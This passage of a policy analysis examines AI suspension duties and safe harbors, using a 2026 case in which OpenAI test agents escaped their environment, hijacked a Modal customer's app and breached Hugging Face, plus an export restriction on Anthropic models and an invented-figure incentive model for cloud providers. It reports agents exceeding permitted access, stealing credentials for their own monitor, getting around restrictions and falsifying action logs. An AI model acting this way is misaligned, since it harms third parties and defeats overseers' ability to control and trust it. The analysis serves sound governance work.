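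Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8 (all times for this incident are UTC). The next day they took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. They first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 4:38 a.m. on Saturday, July 11, and first ran their own commands there at 4:07 p.m. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later found, in a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with tests like ExploitGym.

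At about 1:30 a.m. on Sunday, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but they don't know why. OpenAI had not yet recognized the attack, so the stoppage was probably not a response to it. The other agents kept running until Hugging Face locked them out on Monday, July 13. The last recorded action came at 2:14 p.m., after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face also contacted Modal to get the agents locked out of the customer's application.

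Accounts differ on when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. Both could be right if software raised an alarm on Saturday and people grasped its importance later. According to noze, several security tools had produced warnings, but nobody had connected them or treated them as urgent. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

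Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 p.m. on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 5:37 p.m. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility the next day.

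OpenAI blocked the test on July 20 but took longer to halt the models. An internal research model had done most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, had played a smaller part. By July 23, staff reported shutting down all workloads using the research model's family. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Staff found one more version from the family still running and shut it down on July 29.

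### Who could have halted the agents

OpenAI had the most control, because it ran both the models and the test. It could have stopped the test at any time without needing an order or breaking a contract. Hugging Face could close its own systems to the agents but could not switch the agents off.

Modal was the outside compute provider in the best position to interrupt the attack. It could freeze its customer's application, which would remove the agents' base but leave them running at OpenAI. Modal says that nobody breached its platform and that the customer had designed the application to run code from anyone on the internet. Its statement gives no time for a cutoff. There is no sign that Modal resisted Hugging Face's request.

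OpenAI also used a public cloud for at least part of the affected environment. Neither OpenAI's timeline nor Hugging Face's disclosure mentions any action by the cloud provider. The provider would probably have had difficulty spotting the few hundred agents that were attacking someone else, because OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands for a test it had approved.

### The intrusion under each design

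The table shows when a suspension duty or a safe harbor could first have made a difference if either had already been US law. The duty would have covered both compute providers and model operators, and the safe harbor would have applied to any provider.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | With a suspension duty | With a safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's staff investigate an alert and let the test run | No official knows | OpenAI needs no protection to stop its own test |
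| July 8, 12:06 a.m. | Agents reach the internet | No official knows | No provider knows |
| July 9, 8:30 a.m. | Agents run code in the Modal customer's application | No official knows | Modal could act, but running strangers' code is normal for this application |
| July 11, 4:38 a.m. | Agents obtain data from Hugging Face | No official knows | No provider knows |
| July 12, about 1:30 a.m. | Many agents stop, for unknown reasons | No change | No change |
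| July 13, by 2:14 p.m. | Hugging Face cuts off the agents and contacts Modal | **First chance to order Modal to act** | **First realistic chance to reassure Modal** |
| July 19, 12:03 p.m. | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | No official knows | No change |
| July 19, 5:37 p.m. | OpenAI starts stopping the runs | No official knows | No change |
| July 20 | The companies connect their investigations | **First chance to order OpenAI to halt the models** | No change |

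A safe harbor would have been most useful on July 13. Modal's customer had left its application open but had not attacked anyone, so freezing the application would have interrupted an innocent business. Legal protection could reassure a provider that might hesitate to do that. But if Modal was willing to help anyway, the protection would have saved little or no time.

An order would have helped only if Modal had refused to cooperate. Otherwise, a direct call from Hugging Face would have been faster, because to get an order Hugging Face would first have had to reach the right official and explain why Modal's customer was relevant.

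Earlier detection could have made either design more useful. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, of which 3,892 took place on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13, according to noze. If Modal had frozen the application at midnight at the end of July 11, about 5,000 actions, or 29% of the total, would not yet have happened. They included downloading Hugging Face's source code through the Modal application early on July 13. Losing the application would at least have delayed the agents, although they already had other stolen credentials and might have found another base. A halt at midnight would have required Hugging Face's staff to understand the Saturday warnings the same day.

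An order to OpenAI on July 20 would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the attack had ended a week earlier. It could have required OpenAI to halt every copy of the research model that day, three to five days earlier than OpenAI did. That might have mattered if other agents had still been attacking someone. But OpenAI had already begun responding voluntarily, and it would still have had to find every copy, including the one it missed until July 29.

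Officials might have done more good by putting the two companies' evidence together. According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face had the name by July 17, when the two companies were already in touch. If it did, one question about the server could have led OpenAI to its own agents two days before its monitoring tool did. OpenAI might then have prevented the theft of its secrets on July 19. The 2015 cybersecurity law already protects companies that share this kind of technical information.

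An even earlier opportunity came on July 5, when OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. If the law had required a report within 24 hours, an official could have asked OpenAI not to resume testing on July 7. But OpenAI's specialists believed they had fixed the problem, so an official would have needed the expertise to disagree and the authority to stop the test from resuming. A 15-day reporting deadline like the one in H.R. 9917 would have expired on July 20, the day OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers.

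Hugging Face's investigation also shows how a provider acting on its own could halt the wrong party. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish people studying malicious code from people using it, blocked their requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what it said would normally take days. A cloud company that suspended every account with signs of an attack could similarly have cut off the people investigating one, and a safe harbor would give it less reason to check first.

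Attribution would have mattered even more if the operator had been abroad. Schneier on Security describes a hypothetical in which the agents belonged to a Chinese company. American officials could not have relied on that company to obey an order. They would have had to turn to intermediaries such as Modal, which a duty limited to model operators would not have covered.

### The testing exclusion in H.R. 9917

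H.R. 9917 would not have clearly allowed officials to order OpenAI to act, even after July 20. OpenAI could have argued that the bill's exclusion for structured testing covered the entire attack, because the agents were taking such a test and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for it.

The Department of Homeland Security could have replied that the test covered only OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and OpenAI had not intended the agents to leave. This reading is more sensible, since such an exclusion is meant to let developers provoke bad behavior where it can't hurt anyone. But the Secretary would have had to settle the question before issuing an order, and OpenAI could have raised it again in court.

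Without the exclusion, the attack would fit the bill's definition of lost control quite well. The agents were pursuing goals that OpenAI had not intended, on systems they had no right to enter. They may also have met the test for concealment. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. The Secretary would not have needed to prove that anyone had died or that the damage had reached $100 million.

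Even without the exclusion, an order would not have covered the research model that did most of the work, because OpenAI had never offered it to the public. An order might have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but only if it met the revenue test, and halting Sol would have left the more dangerous research model running. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal models, but only if an official found a catastrophic risk.

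The exclusion also matters beyond this incident. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing before release. The sponsors could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects someone who has not agreed to the test. They would also need to cover models that companies use only internally.

### The restriction on Anthropic's models

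In June the government acted before any publicly known attack by the models it restricted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic on June 12 about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department can send one without first writing an industry-wide rule.

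The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting the models or transferring them to any foreign person. According to Mayer Brown, the government had never before applied export controls to AI models or to providing access to them. Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone late that Friday. Fortune had reported the shutdown by 12:25 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday. The halt therefore came at most about a day after the order, and perhaps only a few hours after it.

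Customers had at most a day's warning before losing both models. Those who had built products on them had to switch to another model or wait. The letter did not name Anthropic's other model families, which may have made switching easier.

It is unclear how the cloud platforms that offered the models responded. They may have had little to decide if Anthropic could withdraw the models from every platform itself. A platform running its own copy would have faced a harder choice, because continuing to serve foreign customers could have helped Anthropic violate the license requirement. Mayer Brown thought the government's action created uncertainty for the cloud industry as well as AI developers.

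The department first authorized release to certain trusted partners, then ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published its order, which Anthropic said cited national security authorities. Without the order, outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified 18 days of restrictions, or whether it had passed when the controls ended.

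### The restriction under each design

The letter worked much like a suspension duty for the model operator. Anthropic risked severe penalties if it ignored the license requirement, and it complied almost immediately. A dedicated suspension duty could hardly have produced a much faster halt, but it could have let officials specify what to stop rather than who could use the model. If they were worried about one capability, for example, they could have ordered Anthropic to disable it and leave the rest of the model available.

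An order to compute providers would probably have been slower and less precise. The example below compares three approaches using invented times. It assumes that officials decide to act at 5 p.m. and that three cloud companies run the models.

| Friday evening | Order to Anthropic | Order to three cloud companies | Request to those companies under a safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 p.m. | Officials decide to act | Officials decide to act | Officials decide to act |
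| 6 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order | Officials are confirming who runs the models | Officials call the first company |
| 8 p.m. | Anthropic disables both models | All three companies have the order | Executives ask to see the evidence |
| Midnight | Both models are off | The last company closes Anthropic's account | One company has agreed and two have not |

If the cloud companies could only close Anthropic's whole account, they would also have stopped its other models. They could not have separated foreign users from American ones any better than Anthropic could. A duty on compute providers is therefore most useful as a backup for when the operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its systems.

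Under a safe harbor alone, officials could only have asked for a halt. Their request could have had an effect as soon as they shared convincing evidence, but Anthropic or a cloud company could still have refused, to protect its revenue or because it did not believe the warning. Because the concern came from the government, a halt would have been much less certain under a safe harbor than under a power to order one.

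That could be an advantage if the government was wrong. A company that doubted the danger could have kept serving its customers, or halted service for a day and resumed when it saw no further evidence. Under the actual restriction, the department made that decision.

H.R. 9917 might not have authorized the June restriction, because the government has not publicly identified a covered incident that had already occurred.

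### Where the time went

The table divides the delay in responding to each event into its four parts. The last two columns show how each design could affect each part.

| Part of the delay | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic restriction | Suspension duty | Safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Hugging Face: about 10 hours, or more than 43, depending on the account. OpenAI: 11.5 days after agents reached the internet | Not public | Little effect | Little effect |
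| Deciding | OpenAI: up to 5 hours 34 minutes after the July 19 alert | Not public | Shorter if the company would resist; longer if the official needs persuading | Shorter if fear of lawsuits is the obstacle |
| Ordering | No order | Less than a day | Adds this step, but makes the order binding | Avoids this step |
| Executing | OpenAI: three to five days to halt the research model after identifying its agents | About a day at most, including receipt of the order | Shorter if the company is slow to cooperate | Little effect |

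At OpenAI, about 281.5 hours passed between the agents' first internet access on July 8 and the first attempt to stop the runs on July 19. The July 19 alert came after 276 of those hours, so detection accounts for 98% of the delay. An instant decision after the alert would have saved at most five and a half hours. Detecting the agents in half the time would have saved 138 hours, but the attack on Hugging Face would already have ended by then.

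That calculation treats the July 19 alert as the first detection. OpenAI's staff had already linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym on June 27 and decided to let the test run. If that counts as detection, most of the delay came from a poor decision, or from not recognizing how serious the evidence was. A suspension duty could have let someone else make the decision, but only if OpenAI had told an official what it found. A safe harbor would not have helped, because fear of a lawsuit did not keep the test running.

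Neither design would have made it much easier to carry out the halt. OpenAI was already trying to stop every copy of the research model, but finding and stopping them all took days. A capability requirement could have helped by making developers keep a current list of where each model runs and practice shutting down all the copies. Anthropic could halt its models faster partly because it had to close users' access rather than search its own research systems for copies.

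OpenAI has since said it will define in advance which behavior staff must escalate, and will clarify who can pause or end a test. Its examples of such behavior include agents trying to get around restrictions and coordinating without permission, both of which its staff had seen before July. Rules like these could help staff decide faster without involving an official. A law could require companies to adopt them and to notify the government whenever an agent gets past a restriction, even if staff think they have fixed the problem. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to notify officials on July 5, two days before it restarted the test.

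## How each design changes a provider's choice: a model with numbers

Neither emergency of 2026 tested whether a compute provider would give up a large customer's business to protect strangers, because Modal apparently helped Hugging Face without resisting and Anthropic switched off its own models. The simple model below can show how each design would affect that decision. Its figures are invented, so the relationships between them matter more than the amounts.

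### When a halt is worthwhile

Suppose a provider suspects that a workload is dangerous and must decide whether to halt it for a day. Six quantities matter:

- p is the probability that the workload is dangerous.
- H is the harm that a halt would avert if it is dangerous.
- L is what the customer and its users would lose if it is harmless.
- h is the part of H that would fall on the provider, as damages or lost business.
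- a is the share of L that the provider would have to pay.
- r is the fees that the provider would lose by halting, including later fees if the customer leaves.

Society gains from a halt when the expected harm averted exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

pH > (1 − p)L

The provider's fees don't appear here, because the customer keeps that money or pays it to someone else. They do matter to the provider, which gains from a halt only when

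ph > (1 − p)aL + r

In this example, a workload has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Halting it would avert $10 billion in harm if it is dangerous and cost the customer $20 million if it isn't. The provider would bear $50 million of the harm if it let a dangerous workload continue, and would have to pay half of the customer's loss if it halted a safe one. It would also lose $300,000 in fees by halting.

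For society, halting is clearly worthwhile because it averts an expected $100 million in harm (1% of $10 billion) at an expected cost of $19.8 million (99% of $20 million). But halting saves the provider an expected $500,000 and costs it $10.2 million ($9.9 million in expected compensation and $300,000 in fees), so the provider leaves the workload running.

### What a safe harbor changes

A safe harbor that works in every court sets a to zero. The provider then compares $500,000 with $300,000 and halts, as society would want. But if the customer's business is worth $5 million to the provider, it still refuses to halt, because the safe harbor does not replace lost fees.

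A provider can also halt a workload that society should leave running. Suppose the chance of danger is only 0.1% and the customer pays just $20,000. Halting would prevent an expected $10 million in harm but cost society almost $20 million. The provider still halts, because it compares $50,000 with the customer's $20,000.

The table shows how likely the danger must be before the provider halts. Society's threshold is about 0.2% in every row.

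| Fees at stake | Provider's threshold without protection | Provider's threshold with a safe harbor | Result of the safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 16.7% | 0.04% | Over-suspension |
| $300,000 | 17.2% | 0.6% | Mild under-suspension |
| $5 million | 25% | 10% | Severe under-suspension |

A safe harbor can therefore make the same provider too quick to halt small customers and too slow to halt large ones. The direction of the error depends on how the customer's fees compare with its loss from a halt. In this example the provider bears 0.5% of the harm, so it will be too quick to halt a customer whose fees are less than about 0.5% of that loss, and too slow to halt one whose fees are more. A hospital that schedules appointments on a few cheap machines is at risk of a needless halt. An AI developer, the kind of customer the safe harbor was meant for, spends a large part of its revenue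 on computing, so its provider will tend to be too slow to halt it.

Assuming that the provider must pay half the customer's loss also makes the safe harbor look more useful. With $300,000 in fees at stake, the provider would halt at a 1% chance of danger even without the safe harbor if it expected to pay less than about 1% of the customer's loss. Standard cloud terms probably keep the provider's expected share below that, so the safe harbor matters mainly for negotiated contracts and third-party claims.

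### Why not make the provider pay for the harm?

Another way to change the provider's choice is to make it bear a larger share of the harm. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but did not commit or mainly profit from. The question arises for accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, applied this framework to internet companies. In his account, such liability makes sense when the wrongdoers are hard to find or too poor to pay and the intermediary can prevent the harm cheaply.

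Both conditions can hold for a compute provider. Criminals running a stolen model may be anonymous, and a small AI company could not pay for $10 billion in damage. The provider can stop their machines with little labor, but it may lose a lot in fees.

Hamdani's main concern was that an intermediary would be too cautious if the law made it pay for all the harm its users caused. He imagined a website of photographs, each worth 200 to its owner. One photograph in ten infringes copyright and causes harm of 1,000. Two filters are available at a cost of 20 per photograph. Filter A catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no legal ones. Filter B catches 60%, but also removes one legal photograph in ten.

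An owner who hosts the site herself and is liable for infringement chooses filter A, which is also better for society. It leaves her with an average of 120 per photograph, compared with 110 for filter B. A hosting company that collects a fixed fee considers only the cost of the filter and its remaining liability, which total 70 with filter A and 60 with filter B. It therefore chooses filter B, regardless of how many legal photographs that removes.

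Full liability would have a similar effect on a cloud company. If the provider had to pay the whole $10 billion and a safe harbor protected it from customers, it would halt even the $5 million customer at a 0.05% chance of danger, a quarter of society's threshold. If it had to pay in full for both kinds of mistake, its threshold would be 0.25%, close to society's. A safe harbor is useful because the provider bears so little of the harm, and it could do damage if a court or legislature made the provider bear much more.

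Hamdani made a related criticism of two American laws that effectively protect hosting companies when they remove material they suspect is illegal. If customers cannot sue over wrongful removals, the host has less reason to be careful. This objection is strongest when the host already faces heavy liability for leaving material up. A cloud company that bears only 0.5% of the harm from a dangerous AI model is instead inclined to keep the model running, unless the customer's fees are trivial.

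Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics offers a way to hold online platforms accountable for harm without losing their social benefits, and that advances in AI make this more important. Judging by the model, the right amount of liability would be hard to set. With a safe harbor in place, the provider would make the right decision about the $20,000 customer if it stood to lose about $10 million from a disaster. For the $5 million customer, the figure is about $2.5 billion. A legislature would therefore have to make liability rise with the fees the provider earned from the customer, which few laws do.

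Hamdani reached a similar conclusion for auction sites, which take a percentage of each sale. If a host earned 10% of the website's revenue, it would lose some revenue each time it removed a legal photograph. It would then choose the better filter if the penalty for infringement also fell from 1,000 to below 200. In his example, as in this one, an intermediary decides well when its share of the harm roughly matches its share of the benefit.

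### What an order adds

Now suppose an official can order the halt and fine the provider $20 million a day for refusing, the maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act. At a 1% chance of danger, obeying saves the provider the fine and $500,000 in expected harm, or $20.5 million in total. Even without immunity, obeying costs it only $10.2 million with the $300,000 customer and $14.9 million with the $5 million customer, so it obeys in both cases.

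The provider would also obey a mistaken order. If the chance of danger is only 0.1%, the halt costs society about $10 million more than it is worth on average, but the fine for refusing is just as large. Whether the duty leads to too many suspensions depends on the official's judgment, which the provider has little reason to correct.

Compliance immunity matters more when the fine is uncertain. Suppose the provider's lawyers see an even chance that it will never have to pay. The expected fine falls to $10 million, and the provider saves $10.5 million by obeying. Without immunity, it would now refuse to halt the customer that pays $5 million in fees, because obeying would cost $14.9 million. With immunity, obeying would cost only the lost fees, so it would comply.

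The model also shows how much a provider can save by waiting for that immunity. Suppose the harm would build up evenly over 24 hours and an order is certain to arrive after ten hours. With the $300,000 customer, halting at once costs the provider $10.2 million, while waiting costs it $300,000 in fees and about $200,000 in expected harm. The provider therefore waits, and the delay costs society an expected $42 million.

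If the provider also has a safe harbor, halting at once costs it $300,000, less than the roughly $500,000 that waiting would cost. It would halt the $5 million customer at once only if it thought an order was at least about 96% likely, because it would then expect to lose the fees anyway. In the first hours of an emergency, it would rarely be that confident.

Some providers would prefer to wait for an order even then, because obeying one could lose them less business than halting voluntarily on the same evidence. Customers have less reason to resent a provider that had no choice, and less reason to leave if every rival would have to obey the same order.

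### Who would go looking for danger?

So far we have assumed that the provider already suspects danger. But someone first has to look for signs of it, and the provider may be the only company that can see the machines.

Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 similar workloads, of which one is dangerous. Each has a 0.1% chance of being the dangerous one, which is too low to justify halting it. Checking billing records and network traffic would narrow the list to 100 suspects, including the dangerous workload. Each suspect would then have a 1% chance of being dangerous.

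Halting all 100 suspects would avert $10 billion in harm and cost the 99 harmless customers $1.98 billion, so the check is worth about $8 billion to society. With a safe harbor, the provider would lose $30 million in fees by halting all 100 but avoid $50 million in harm to itself, so it would pay at most $20 million for the check. Without protection, it would pay nothing, because it wouldn't halt any of the suspects. A power to order halts doesn't change that, since the fine applies only after an official has found the danger some other way.

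Knowing which workloads are suspect can also make the provider worse off, because a court is more likely to blame a company that ignored a warning than one that never received one. Suppose the provider would bear $50 million of the harm if it knew, but only $5 million if it had never checked. The table shows how much worse off checking would make it, before counting the cost of the check.

| Arrangement | What happens to the 100 suspects | Provider's loss from checking |
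|---|---|---|
| No protection, with or without a power to order a halt | They keep running unless officials learn of them another way | $45 million |
| Safe harbor | The provider halts them | $25 million |
| Duty to report suspects and obey orders, without immunity | Officials order a halt | Just over $1 billion |
| Duty to report suspects and obey orders, with compliance immunity | Officials order a halt | $25 million |

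The third amount is an upper limit, because a court might accept that the order left the provider no choice. Compliance immunity may do more to make providers willing to learn about danger than to make them obey orders. A provider will usually obey an order anyway to avoid the fine, but it can decide not to look for danger if it expects its own discovery to lead to 99 lawsuits.

Hamdani saw the same problem in rules that make an internet company liable only for material it knows to be illegal. These rules largely stop the company from removing too much, but give it no reason to investigate. He concluded that lawmakers should use such rules only alongside regulations that specify how much a company must monitor.

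The regulation could require a cloud company to check the signals that providers can already see. In the example, a provider with either kind of protection would carry out the check if the penalty for skipping it exceeded $25 million plus the cost of the check. The main difficulty is keeping the list of signals current. Hamdani noted that a monitoring standard can become obsolete as technology changes, but that leaving courts to decide what was reasonable makes companies overcautious because they cannot predict the ruling.

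A law can also discourage companies from deliberately avoiding the facts by treating those that do as if they had known them, as the Commerce Department's customer rule would have done. If the provider faced $50 million in harm whether or not it checked, checking would leave it $20 million better off under a safe harbor. Deliberate avoidance would be hard to prove, though, particularly if the provider could cite its customers' privacy as its reason for not looking.

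### Too many reports, or none about the customers that matter

Banks have had a duty to report suspicions for decades, and their experience shows how such a duty can go wrong. Adding one to a power to order halts seems natural, because the official needs information.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that reports suspicious transfers to the government, which decides what to investigate. The government fines the bank if it failed to report a transfer that later proves to be money laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one. The bank cannot put everything it knows into a short report, so the government learns little more than whether the bank considered the transfer suspicious. When the fine is too high, the bank reports transfers it barely suspects. In the extreme case it reports every transfer, and the reports no longer help the government decide which ones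 to investigate.

The same thing could happen with AI workloads. Suppose a report costs the provider $1,000 and the fine for failing to report the dangerous workload is $20 million. Reporting is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 0.005%, or one in 20,000. All 1,000 workloads exceed that threshold, so the provider can report them all for $1 million without checking any. If officials can investigate 50 reports a day, they need 20 days to investigate them all, compared with two days for the 100 real suspects.

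Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. If officials charged $50,000 per report, reporting everything would cost the provider $51 million, more than the $20 million fine it would risk by reporting nothing. Checking first and reporting 100 suspects would cost $5.1 million, so the provider would be willing to spend up to $14.9 million on the check. Without the fee, it would spend at most $900,000. The fee makes companies decide which warnings are worth sending, though charging for warnings sounds perverse in an emergency.

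He also concluded that fines should fall as the harm from money laundering rises. The government has more reason to investigate serious crimes, so it is more likely to catch the bank's omissions, and a smaller fine then gives the bank the same incentive. A legislature frightened of AI would probably raise fines as the potential harm rises.

The American evidence fits his theory. After the Patriot Act of 2001, banks faced larger fines, including $50 million for AmSouth Bank, and filed more reports. Prosecutions fell even though estimates of the amount of money laundering stayed about the same. But prosecutions can fall for many other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities.

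In Italy, however, inspections led banks to report more suspicious transactions, especially when the authorities followed up, and the additional reports were not just low-quality ones. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found this by comparing banks' reports before and after inspections, using other banks to account for general trends. Inspectors can examine how a bank chooses what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case punishes only the outcome. This is a reason to enforce a reporting duty for AI through inspections as well as fines.

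Takáts's problem may also be smaller for AI if the duty covers only the largest workloads. Banks handle enormous numbers of transfers, but few customers rent tens of thousands of advanced processors, so an official could call the provider about each one.

For those customers, the greater risk is that the provider stays silent. Reporting the $5 million customer would cost the provider $5 million if the report led to a halt. At a 1% chance of danger, staying silent would cost it an expected $700,000 ($200,000 in fines and $500,000 in harm). The fine would have to be about $450 million to change its decision. A $20 million fine is enough to enforce an order because refusal is obvious, but a provider that doesn't report a suspicion will probably never have to pay.

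### What people do without a duty

Everything so far assumes that a provider cares only about money. People often make great sacrifices to help strangers, and a legislature might hope that cloud executives would do the same if they could not be sued.

The law professor David Hyman counted reported American rescues and failures to rescue between 1994 and 2004 for his article "Rescue Without Law". According to Mondaq's *Duty to Rescue*, which quotes the published version, there were about 70 proven deaths among rescuers for every proven death from non-rescue. An earlier summary from the Illinois News Bureau, a university press office, said about 100 people died each year trying to save someone else, six times as many as had died from non-rescue in the previous ten years combined. Only three states had a duty to rescue at the time, so fear of punishment cannot explain most of these rescues.

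The counts have limits even for individuals. Hyman acknowledged that relying on reported incidents missed some cases. Newspapers are likely to report a rescuer's death, but a bystander who walks away may leave no evidence. The ratio also doesn't measure how much Good Samaritan laws, which protect rescuers from lawsuits, increase people's willingness to help.

It is an even weaker guide to corporations. A bystander who sees someone drowning decides in seconds, often out of sympathy, whereas a cloud company that sees unusual traffic consults its lawyers, and its executives have to answer to shareholders for a lost customer. A rescuer also mostly endangers himself, while a provider that halts the wrong workload harms its customer and the people who depend on it. A provider that is too willing to help could therefore do more damage to others.

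Hyman's view of duties is more useful for AI. He told the news site ATTN that a duty to notify professional rescuers was much more defensible than a duty to assist, because an untrained rescuer may die too. Similarly, a provider that warns an official leaves the decision to someone who may have more evidence and can order a halt to one account instead of a whole building. The warning is useful only if the official can act before the harm is done.

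Even a duty to notify can discourage cooperation. Volokh (1999), in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law*, argued that some bystanders hesitate and come forward later, and that if the law punishes their initial silence, speaking up means admitting an offense. Suppose a provider must report suspicious activity within 24 hours, dismisses an alert on Monday, and realizes on Wednesday that it was serious. Its lawyers may advise it to say nothing. A legislature could reduce this risk by waiving the penalty for a late report that arrives before officials discover the danger.

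### Reputation and a stake in the customer

Concern for its reputation can prevent some of the provider's mistakes in this model. Suppose halting the $20,000 customer without good reason would scare other customers into taking $300,000 of business elsewhere. The provider would then lose $320,000 in total. Under a safe harbor, its threshold for halting would rise from 0.04% to 0.64%, so it would no longer halt at a 0.1% chance of danger.

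A reputation for letting disasters happen has the opposite effect. If the provider would lose another $500 million in business after a catastrophe was traced to its machines, it would halt even the $5 million customer at a 1% chance of danger. It would also halt the $300,000 customer too readily, at any chance of danger above about 0.05%.

Hamdani thought competition would only partly restrain internet companies, because customers cannot easily observe how a company decides what to block. Microsoft's Hotmail service blocked some outgoing messages for months before users learned this was deliberate. Publicity can change behavior when people notice the blocking. Yale blocked its students' access to the music-sharing service Napster immediately after the band Metallica sued the university in 2000. In a survey of 50 universities, 34% had blocked Napster. As media interest grew, universities began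 refusing the music industry's requests to block it, citing concerns about censorship and academic freedom.

If a cloud company suspended a well-known AI developer, people would notice within minutes, but a small business might struggle to get anyone to notice its suspension. A provider's concern for its reputation is therefore likely to protect the customers it already has the most financial reason to protect. Its reputation would suffer from a failure to halt a model only if the public learned that the model had been using its machines. After the Hugging Face intrusion, public attention centered on OpenAI, not the cloud company that hosted part of its test.

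Some providers also own part of their AI customers. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Suppose a provider owns 20% of a developer. A needless halt that costs the developer $20 million costs the provider another $4 million through its stake. With $300,000 in fees, the provider would no longer halt at a 1% chance of danger, even with a safe harbor, because the law cannot protect it from losses on its own investment.

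But the provider would also lose money if the developer caused a disaster. If a disaster reduced the developer's value by 10%, the provider's stake would fall by $2 billion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $20 million, which is enough to make the provider halt.

The halt's effect on investors could be larger than either amount. If news of it reduced the developer's value by only 1%, the provider would lose $200 million whether or not the danger was real. It would then keep the workload running, even if one day's refusal brought a $20 million fine. But investors might react just as badly to news that the provider had defied an emergency order, and then it would gain little by refusing.
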